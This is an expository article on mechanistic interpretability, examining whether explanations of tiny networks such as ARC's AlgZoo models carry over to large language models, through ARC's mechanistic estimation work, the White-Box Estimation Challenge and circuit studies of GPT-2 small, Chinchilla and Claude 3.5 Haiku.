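# Transferring interpretability findings from small neural networks to large ones

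## Networks, their parts and the proposal

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. A neural network is a program that runs on a long list of numbers chosen by an automatic procedure rather than a programmer. Researchers have analysed some very small networks almost completely, but they understand only parts of the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have long hoped that what they learn from small networks could help them understand the parts of a large one, perhaps well enough to monitor the model or to decide how to build the next.

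The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines "understanding" in practical terms. A person understands how a network makes its decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one. Stricter standards exist, and an explanation that meets one standard may not meet another.

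### Parameters, activations and training

A very small network makes the vocabulary concrete. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, released in January 2026, includes one that receives two numbers in turn and has to point to the smaller. It has two internal units, or neurons. At each step a neuron multiplies the incoming number and both neurons' previous values by fixed weights and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the neuron outputs it; otherwise it outputs zero. After the second number, four more weights convert the neurons' values into two scores, one for each position, and the higher score is the answer. In symbols, with h for the neurons' values and x for the incoming number:

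h(new) = ReLU(W₁·h(old) + W₂·x), scores = W₃·h(final)

ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. W₁ has four weights, W₂ has two and W₃ has four, which makes ten parameters in all.

ARC's researchers also wrote a version by hand in which every weight is +1 or −1 and the answer is always right. Its first neuron adds the incoming number and its second neuron subtracts it. Each neuron also subtracts its own previous value and adds the other's. If the inputs are 3 and then 1, the neurons' values are 3 and 0 after the first number, and 0 and 2 after the second. The score for the first position is the first neuron's value minus the second's, which is −2. The score for the second position is the reverse, +2, so the network correctly picks out the 1. The values 3, 0 and 2 are activations, which change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed. Bigger networks stack many such steps in layers,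 and each layer works on activations from earlier layers.

A language model does the same kind of arithmetic on text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In their example, a model that receives "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "that" 0.08. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words. A twelve-word German title in the same textbook becomes 27 tokens. To write text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs again.

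Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the usual loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the sentence above continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. Training starts from random parameters and uses a large amount of text. After each prediction, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) puts the number of repetitions in the trillions. Nobody decides how the network should do its job. Researchers can afterwards read out every parameter and record every activation, but those numbers are not yet an explanation, and a person cannot tell from reading them how the model will respond to a new prompt.

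### Inside a transformer

Most large language models today use an architecture called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a way that suits the study of its parts. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the start of the residual stream. Every later layer reads from the stream by taking a weighted combination of its entries as input, and writes to it by adding its own output. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns this sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

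Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. For the token at position i, a head computes

output(i) = W_O · Σⱼ A(i,j) · W_V · x(j)

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j, A(i,j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and the two matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives. Elhage and colleagues stress that the attention shares and the copied content are separable, so a researcher can study where a head takes information from apart from what it does with it. The other kind of layer is the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), a bank of neurons that processes each position on its own. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

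Depth makes this hard to follow. A transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, so it learns pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". With one attention layer, the model can also use patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A makes C more likely after B. Elhage and colleagues showed how to read these patterns from the weights as tables. In a one-layer network, every component adds directly to the output scores. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 96 layers, and an early layer's output may pass through dozens of others before it affects a word. Elhage and colleagues studied networks with at most two layers and mostly left out MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of an ordinary language model's parameters and on which they had made much less progress.

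### Features, circuits and the experiments that find them

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: break it into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test the hypotheses. The most important parts are features and circuits.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this part of the image contains a curve". *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, which gives this example, concedes that the idea is fuzzy. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied features in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found neurons that each respond to curves at one orientation. As the image rotates, one neuron stops responding and a neighbouring one starts. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Because a neuron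 can respond to unrelated things, researchers often look for a feature in a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, rather than in a single neuron. Directions can overlap, which lets a network store more features than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, for instance, a car detector takes input from earlier detectors for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part.

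Four techniques recur in the experiments.

- Ablation disables or replaces a component to see how behaviour changes. The lecture slides *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025) use the prompt "The war lasted from 1732 to 17": the model gives "35" a probability of 0.40, and only 0.15 once the experimenter multiplies one component's output by zero.
- Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher might store what one component computes for "The Colosseum is in the city of", insert it while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and measure how far the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome.
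- A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from the activations, for example whether the current word is a noun or a verb.
- Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts one, to change behaviour. For example, a researcher averages the activations on cheerful prompts, subtracts the average on sad ones, and adds the difference to the residual stream while the model writes, so that its text becomes more cheerful.

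These methods do not all support the same conclusions. A probe shows that information is present, but Sharkey and colleagues caution that it detects only a correlation, and the model may not use that information. Ablation and patching intervene in the computation, so they can show that a component matters to the output. However, they could also make an important component look dispensable. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function.

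### The gap in scale

The networks in ARC's collection have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32. They also put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. They worked out roughly what five of its sixteen neurons compute, including one that tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. They could not use this to explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August talk about these networks, Hilton (2026) still described them as sometimes remarkably hard to interpret in full.

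Other researchers have tried to explain bigger networks completely, including a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. How complete their explanations are depends on the standard, and ARC's is demanding. All of these networks do a single algorithmic task. Toy language models, such as those of Elhage and colleagues, instead train on ordinary text, as large models do, but have only one or two layers.

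At the other end of the size range, Jurafsky and Martin give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, trained on over 15 trillion tokens of text. It has nearly 13 billion times as many parameters as the 32-parameter network. The largest models now have many trillions of parameters.

### The proposal

Elhage and colleagues wanted to find simple patterns in the simplest possible transformers and then apply them to larger ones. The proposal for putting that aim into practice has four steps.

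1. Analyse a small network completely. Researchers choose a network whose whole computation they can follow, and they try to account for all of its performance, not just for a few well-chosen inputs.
2. Learn which mechanisms occur and which methods find them. The modular-addition transformer, for example, turned out to use a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Once they know the mechanism, they can also check which tools would have led them to it.
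3. Recognise fragments of the same kind in a large model. Researchers search for components that behave like the ones they know and test them by ablation or patching, while most of the model remains unexplained.
4. Act on those fragments when monitoring or building the model. A developer might run a probe that raises an alarm when a worrying feature is active, or change the architecture so that a useful circuit forms more easily.

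The four-step proposal asks for much less than a full explanation of a large model. ARC's researchers, who are aiming for a full explanation, write that anyone who hopes to understand a model with many billions of parameters completely will probably first have to find it easy to understand one with a few hundred. They treat small networks as early steps toward that goal, whereas the proposal uses them more as references to compare with whatever fragments researchers find in a large model.

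### Findings and methods

A finding or a method may carry over from a small network to a large one. A finding carries over if, for example, a circuit found in the small network also exists in the large one. A method carries over if a tool that gave right answers on the small network also does so on the large one.

Neel Nanda, who had worked on the 2021 transformer paper, drew much the same distinction in 2022 when arguing for the study of toy language models. Nanda accepted that toy models are only a means to understanding real ones. They are attractive because they are tractable, with readable text as both input and output and little room in between for complications to build up. Nanda named two ways the work could help. First, researchers might discover basic circuits that recur in larger models, along with telltale patterns that make those circuits easy to spot. The leading example was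 the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence it has already seen. Nanda and colleagues first found such heads in two-layer networks and later in every model they examined. Second, researchers might get better at reverse engineering by learning which concepts and tools work and where they fail.

Nanda called this other benefit less clear. Treating the residual stream as the central object seemed to carry over to transformers in general, but some techniques that worked well on toy models seemed to do less well on bigger ones. Nanda guessed that enough would generalise to justify a significant amount of work on toy models, provided that people carefully tested how much did.

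Findings and methods can also transfer independently of each other. A circuit found in a small network may exist in a large model even when ablation fails to reveal it because other components compensate for the loss. A method that worked on small networks may also correctly identify a mechanism in a large model that no small network contains. Researchers confirm a finding by looking for the circuit in the large model and intervening on it. Confirming a method requires cases with a known answer, which come from small networks that researchers have already explained or larger ones in which they have planted a mechanism.

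## Full understanding of a small network

The proposal starts with small networks that researchers have explained completely, so it requires a way to tell when an explanation is complete. Researchers have suggested several tests, but which networks pass depends on the test, and each test could accept an explanation that is wrong or nearly empty.

### Replacement, causal scrubbing and proof

One test is to replace part of a network with a hand-written substitute and see whether the network still works. Researchers tried this with the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Setting those neurons to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and a hand-written curve-detection algorithm recovered about half of the loss. Christiano (2021), in *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, called this kind of replacement "the right game to be playing" and expected a successful one to be stronger evidence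 than anything else then known about neural networks.

Christiano, who founded ARC, also had doubts about the result. The sample was small, and zeroing neurons may disrupt a network so badly that even a crude substitute with roughly the right statistics would recover half the loss. He therefore wanted a substitute at least as good as the original, and thought more work would produce one, since the hand-written version did not even handle colour. But even a perfect substitute would not prove that the account of how the neurons detect curves is correct, because two different algorithms can give identical outputs.

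Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation of a network's internals more directly. A researcher first specifies which components matter and what information each one carries. If the hypothesis is that a component registers only whether a sentence's subject is plural, then swapping its activations between two sentences with plural subjects should not hurt performance. The researcher makes every swap the hypothesis permits, throughout the network, and measures how much of the performance remains. The result is an average, so errors in the hypothesis that cancel out or affect only rare inputs barely lower it. A hypothesis can also score well by being vague, since one on which every detail of every component matters permits no swaps and gets a perfect score.

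In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a test based on mathematical proof. They took tiny transformers that pick the largest of several numbers and proved a lower bound on each network's accuracy. Running a network on every possible input proves such a bound without any understanding of how the network works, but a proof that uses the mechanism can skip most of those cases. Gross and colleagues therefore judged an explanation by how short a proof it allowed and how close the proven bound came to the real accuracy. A valid proof can't depend on a false claim about the weights, but it can depend on a true account that explains almost nothing, because a short proof of a weak bound is still valid. The test can also reject good explanations, because small irregular errors add up from step to step and can make the bound useless even when the account of the mechanism is broadly right.

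### ARC's two tests

In *AlgZoo*, ARC accepts an estimate instead of a proof. It treats an explanation of a trained network as a "mechanistic estimate" of the network's performance, which a person or program deduces from the network's structure rather than extrapolating from example runs. If a network has to choose among ten numbers, "10% accuracy" is a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one. ARC grades better estimates in two ways.

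The first is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. A check that was equally likely to come out either way adds one bit to the total, and a match with odds of 1 in 2ᵏ adds k bits. Any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy is added too. ARC considers the network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting it. Training selects one network from a vast number of possible ones, and that selection can account for some apparent coincidence. If the explanation leaves more to coincidence than that, it has probably missed a reason. The method's weakness is that ARC has no direct measurement of the bits of optimization, only an upper limit equal to the number of bits the weights take up, so a verdict of full understanding involves some judgement.

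The second test compares the mechanistic estimate with random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the outputs. The mechanistic estimate should have a mean squared error no larger than sampling's for the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, or over networks from separate training runs. ARC generally considers this test easier to pass than achieving full understanding. An explanation can pass it and still miss anything about the network that doesn't affect its average output.

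ARC conjectures that such estimates always exist, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. The full statement is in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Averaging 1/ε² random runs of a network M gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of its output. A mechanistic estimator should therefore satisfy

squared error ≤ ε² · Var(M), in time O(Time(M)/ε²)

for every tolerance ε. With ε = 0.01, for example, it has to match 10,000 runs. The estimator may use a piece of advice about the network's structure, as long as the advice is not much longer than the list of parameters. As it stands, this has a loophole, since the advice could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by giving the network a second input, the context, which is drawn at random, and requiring the estimator to be accurate on average over contexts.

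"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, but ARC illustrates it with an example. Suppose a crude analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network then returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampler would conclude that the average is about 1, while a mechanistic estimator would adjust its estimate only for those hundred inputs until it had a structural reason to think the rest behave the same way.

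ARC is interested in this because of rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the combined chance is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

Nobody has proved the principle, and a stronger version of it is false. ARC had conjectured that mechanistic estimators could always do strictly better than sampling by a certain measure. They do on several problems, but on 4 December *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which only requires mechanistic estimators to match sampling.

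### Ten parameters, worked through

ARC's smallest case study is the ten-parameter network described earlier, which identifies the smaller of two numbers (ARC calls it the second-largest). The hand-built version has input weights (+1, −1), recurrent weights [[−1, +1], [+1, −1]] and output weights [[+1, −1], [−1, +1]]. The table shows the earlier example, 3 followed by 1, and the same numbers in reverse order.

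| Inputs | Neurons after the first number | Totals after the second number | Neurons after ReLU | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 1 | 3, 0 | −2, +2 | 0, 2 | −2, +2 | second position |
| 1, then 3 | 1, 0 | +2, −2 | 2, 0 | +2, −2 | first position |

The network picks the 1 in both cases. Algebra shows why it never fails. Call the inputs x₀ and x₁. After the first step, one neuron holds x₀ if x₀ is positive and the other holds −x₀ if x₀ is negative, so together they preserve its size and sign. At the second step, the totals are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, and ReLU keeps whichever is positive. The second score minus the first is always 2(x₀ − x₁), which is positive exactly when the second number is smaller.

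The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights. ARC's researchers first rescaled its neurons, without changing its behaviour, so that the input weights became +1 and −1. In the rescaled network, each neuron multiplies its own previous value by a number between −1 and 0, and the other neuron's by at least 1. The difference between the scores is now a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. Both coefficients are positive, but their values depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane contains the point (x₀, x₁).

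Four of the slices lie wholly on one side of the diagonal line where x₀ equals x₁. There the network is right as long as the appropriate coefficient is the larger one, and it is. The diagonal runs through the other two slices, and in those the coefficients have to be almost equal. They match to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. This small mismatch tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from the true diagonal, and the network gives wrong answers in the two slivers between them. Together the slivers cover about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π radians in a full circle. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, which makes every direction on the plane equally likely, so the error rate should be about

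1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

That is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision, whereas this calculation takes a few operations.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size
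- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four simpler slices
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimization in training, because training probably had to push those coefficients together to get the error so low. Its researchers are therefore fairly comfortable saying they fully understand the network. They admit that checking the slices more or less one by one was close to brute force, but they accept it for six slices. In deeper networks the number of regions grows exponentially, so a list of checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

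### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Going through every region would already take too much computation to count as an explanation, so the researchers looked for approximate symmetries that let them treat many regions as one. Their two estimates of the network's accuracy use different amounts of computation and roughly match the efficiency of sampling. They also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time. They believe they more or less fully understand the trained network, but are less sure than they are about the ten-parameter one.

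For the 432-parameter network, which handles ten numbers, ARC's researchers used the more familiar approach of looking for features and circuits, and explained five of its sixteen neurons. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost no input from the other fourteen. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of both neurons' previous values. Neuron 4 subtracts that sum from the incoming number and outputs zero if the result is negative. Given 2, 5 and 3 in turn, neuron 2 goes through 0, 2 and 5, while neuron 4 goes through 2, 3 and 0. Neuron 2 therefore holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number increased the maximum, so their sum is the largest number so far.

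Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the second-most-recent number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for the task because dropping a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC's researchers extended the idea to all ten positions and wrote a network with 22 neurons that is 99% accurate.

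The hand-written network outperforms the trained one, which has sixteen neurons and scores only 95.3%. That would be enough if understanding a network only required matching its performance, but the researchers could not say which neurons in the trained network correspond to most of those in their own. They explained five of the trained network's neurons, but the descriptions are approximate, with larger errors for more complicated neurons. Most of the other eleven have dense connections, with few weights close to zero, and do not separate into small groups. To predict the 95.3%, one would need to know how often these errors and the unexplained neurons change the final answer. ARC would regard an estimate that merely matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

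ARC posed that as a public challenge, and at least two readers took it up. One found that a simple formula approximated neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 well, using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another noticed that after a large input, the pattern of active and inactive neurons stays fairly stable. With the pattern fixed, the remaining steps are linear and combine into a single matrix, which standard methods can analyse. The same reader found that when the largest number comes before the second-largest, three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores. Both results improve the description of the network, but neither estimates its accuracy. The second reader was told that the missing step was to deduce the relevant correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. ARC apparently still considered the problem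 unsolved in mid-2026, when it announced a contest on random networks and described good estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

### Starting from random networks

ARC now hopes to analyze trained networks in a different way. Because every network starts with random weights, ARC's researchers want a method that works at that point and can be updated as training changes the weights. They compare this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the intended result as software that would monitor training, detect structure as it forms and turn it into information that helps an estimator. The estimator would calculate, for example, the probability of catastrophic failure, and developers would then train the model to reduce that probability.

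ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, makes progress on the base case. It estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of neuron layers without attention, when both its weights and its inputs are random. The method does this without running the network. It describes each layer's activations by their cumulants, statistics that include means, variances, covariances and joint patterns among more neurons. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly, and approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

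For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² for a comparable error. At any fixed depth, the algorithm therefore needs less computation than sampling once the network is wide enough. The researchers also tested it on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. It outperformed sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did especially well on rare events, sometimes coming within 30% of the true probability when that probability was a hundred times too low to detect by sampling with a similar amount of computation. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not tried hard to make the code fast.

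The advantage shrinks with depth, and ARC acknowledges that its methods "break down as the depth grows". They also depend on the weights being random. In a random network, the activations stay close to a normal distribution, so the algorithm can track a few low-order corrections and ignore the rest. Training can make particular high-order patterns important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It reports methods that match sampling on several other problems, such as estimating what share of assignments satisfy a random logical formula, but none of those problems has learned parameters.

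ARC's first serious work on trained networks dealt with those that have one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. It split the problem into two parts. The first is to find coefficients that describe the trained function, which fit in the advice if the hidden layer is wide enough. The second is to sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. In late 2025, ARC could do this by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases. Its researchers called the progress substantial and the setting fairly narrow. They left training both layers, or adding more layers, for later.

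### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In mid-2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on the random-network results. Contestants submit a program that reads the weights of a random multilayer perceptron and estimates the average activation of each neuron. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the score is the squared error in the final layer multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, with any fraction below one half counted as one half. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to use no sampling.

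In the first main round, by contrast, the best methods tended to be "based on variations of sampling", as the organisers wrote afterwards in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The warm-up networks had eight layers of 256 neurons, and this round raised the number of layers to 32 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). One contestant's method, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), used a fixed set of very evenly spread input directions, the same for every network. It relied on geometry and efficient matrix arithmetic and needed no account of what any neuron does. The contestant reported a score 4.2 times better than the organisers' ordinary sampling reference.

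Another contestant, jamesrahenry (2026), summarised the published entries with the help of a language model in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. According to this unofficial census, one team considerably improved ARC's own method, but its error was still about eight times that of using evenly spread inputs on the same networks. Mechanistic calculations were more useful as a supplement to sampling. The same team used one to correct a sampled answer partway through the network, which reduced the final error by 17.6%. jamesrahenry also measured the depth at which a basic mechanistic method stops outperforming plain sampling. This depth was less than 24 layers at a width of 64 and at least 48 layers at a width of 1,024. The Phase 1 networks, 256 wide and 32 deep, were near the break-even point.

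AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance, and closed submissions on 17 October. As of early December 2026, official results for either phase do not appear to be public. Even a clear win for sampling would not refute ARC's programme, because the programme relies on trained networks having structure that random networks lack and an estimator can exploit. Depth may also matter less in large language models, which are much wider relative to their depth than the Phase 1 networks. ARC still has no dependable method for deep random networks and no general method for trained networks of any size.

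### How many networks qualify

Only the two smallest networks in ARC's case studies qualify as fully understood by its stricter test, and the larger of them is slightly doubtful. More networks qualify under looser tests, such as the modular-addition transformer and networks that check whether brackets balance. ARC counts the research on these as earlier work towards full understanding, but does not think the field is close to explaining ARC's own small networks by its standard. The proposal's first step therefore has far fewer understood networks to use than it seems to assume, unless one accepts explanations that have passed only a weaker test.

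Part of the proposal does not require the stricter standard. A researcher can look for a running-maximum circuit in a large model without knowing why the 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time. The account of neurons 2 and 4 is a reasonable reference because it follows from their weights. It holds approximately whatever the other neurons do, because those neurons have so little influence on the pair. However, it covers only a fragment of a partly explained network, and such fragments are also all that researchers have in large models. Small networks were supposed to be especially useful because researchers could see how each part contributes to the whole, but so far this has been possible only with a few dozen parameters.

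The fragments are also a biased sample. ARC's researchers could explain those five neurons because most of their weights were close to zero, and got stuck on the densely connected ones. In 2021, Christiano worried that moving to larger models too early would create a similar bias, because their most interpretable parts become easier to understand while the least interpretable become harder. A catalogue of mechanisms from small networks is likely to over-represent those that are easy to explain, and a search based on it would tend to find more mechanisms like them.

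Success at ARC would not necessarily fill the catalogue either. ARC expects a full explanation of a trained network to be a formal object, which may be as long as the network and just as unreadable to a person. An estimator could use it to warn of a rare failure, but a researcher could not read a circuit from it and then look for that circuit in another model.

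## Partial understanding of a large network

A fragment is an explanation of one piece of a network's behaviour while the rest remains unexplained. Three things define it: the components it covers, the inputs on which researchers tested it, and the share of the behaviour it explains on those inputs. For example, ARC's running-maximum circuit consists of two neurons, applies to the number sequences in the network's task, and explains how the network tracks the largest number but not the network's overall accuracy. The inputs matter even more in language models, because a circuit that explains how a model completes one kind of sentence may not explain how it completes a slightly different kind.

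### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

The best-known example of partial understanding comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. It has about 117 million parameters, which makes it far bigger than a toy model but much smaller than a large one. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On average, the model's score for the right name was 3.56 higher than its score for the wrong one, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

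They worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they replaced what it sends directly to the output with what it sends on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the gap shrank a lot, the head mattered. They then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, which together carry out three steps:

1. Some heads respond to the second "John" and record where the first one was.
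2. At the end of the sentence, "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) pick up this record and turn the next group's attention away from "John".
3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two further heads push against the right name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these "negative" heads limit the damage when the model is wrong.

The heads in step 1 include induction heads, which are familiar from small networks. In this larger network, they mainly supply a position instead of continuing a repeated sequence. When Wang and colleagues altered the position that the step 1 heads record, the gap fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. The gap barely changed when they replaced the repeated name but kept its position.

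The researchers measured coverage by replacing every head outside the circuit with its average activation. The gap fell by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance. But they left the MLP layers running and did not explain them.

If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should confuse it. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a mention of John instead led to errors only 0.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the circuit is real, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior the original analysis did not cover.

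The task's name alone does not identify the behaviour that a fragment explains, so the claim must also specify the test sentences and the scoring rule. In the original tests, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a more recent audit of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

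Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, is about 600 times as large as GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same methods would work on it. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, on six topics where Chinchilla scores well. They tried to explain only how the model gets from the right answer to the matching letter, not how it identifies the right answer.

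Smaller models in the Chinchilla family cannot reliably answer multiple-choice questions by letter. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give a letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers. The largest version scored 68% on letters. Researchers therefore could not have found this circuit first in a smaller Chinchilla. The smaller models may fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, rather than because the task needs a huge network.

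Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the researchers could calculate how much each one contributes directly to the final scores. Of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total direct contribution towards the right letter. To check this result, the researchers ran the model on one question and inserted those 45 components' outputs from another question. This recovered most of the model's performance on the second question.

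Some of the 45 are "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a list of numbers at the current position, called the query, with a list at each earlier position, called the key. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the variation between answers in the correct letter heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item".

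The researchers tested this guess by relabelling the answers. With random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently use a general sense of list position together with something specific to A, B, C and D. The methods had scaled well enough to find the heads, but the description of what the heads compute was only partly right. The researchers also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects overall.

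This manual work was slow, and Lieberum and colleagues wanted to automate it. An automated method needs test cases with known answers, but the famous ones are becoming less useful because an AI agent that "rediscovers" a famous circuit may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main parts of the indirect-object circuit and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

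### Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's attribution graphs automate much of the search, but they analyse a substitute for the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLP layers using 30 million features, only a few hundred of which are active at any token. For each prompt, they kept Haiku's attention patterns and added error terms to make up the difference between the substitute and the original. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removed the weak links, and grouped related features by hand.

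One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this on Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step was not just an artefact of the substitute. The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

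Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even there the diagrams capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For example, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the rhyming poems they studied. In the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or the transcoder had missed the features.

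Because the method takes attention patterns as given, it also fails to explain some behaviour that older methods could partly explain. Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. In the graph, the answer "B" traced back to features on the correct option, but the graph did not show how the model had picked that option. The work on Chinchilla had studied this kind of attention.

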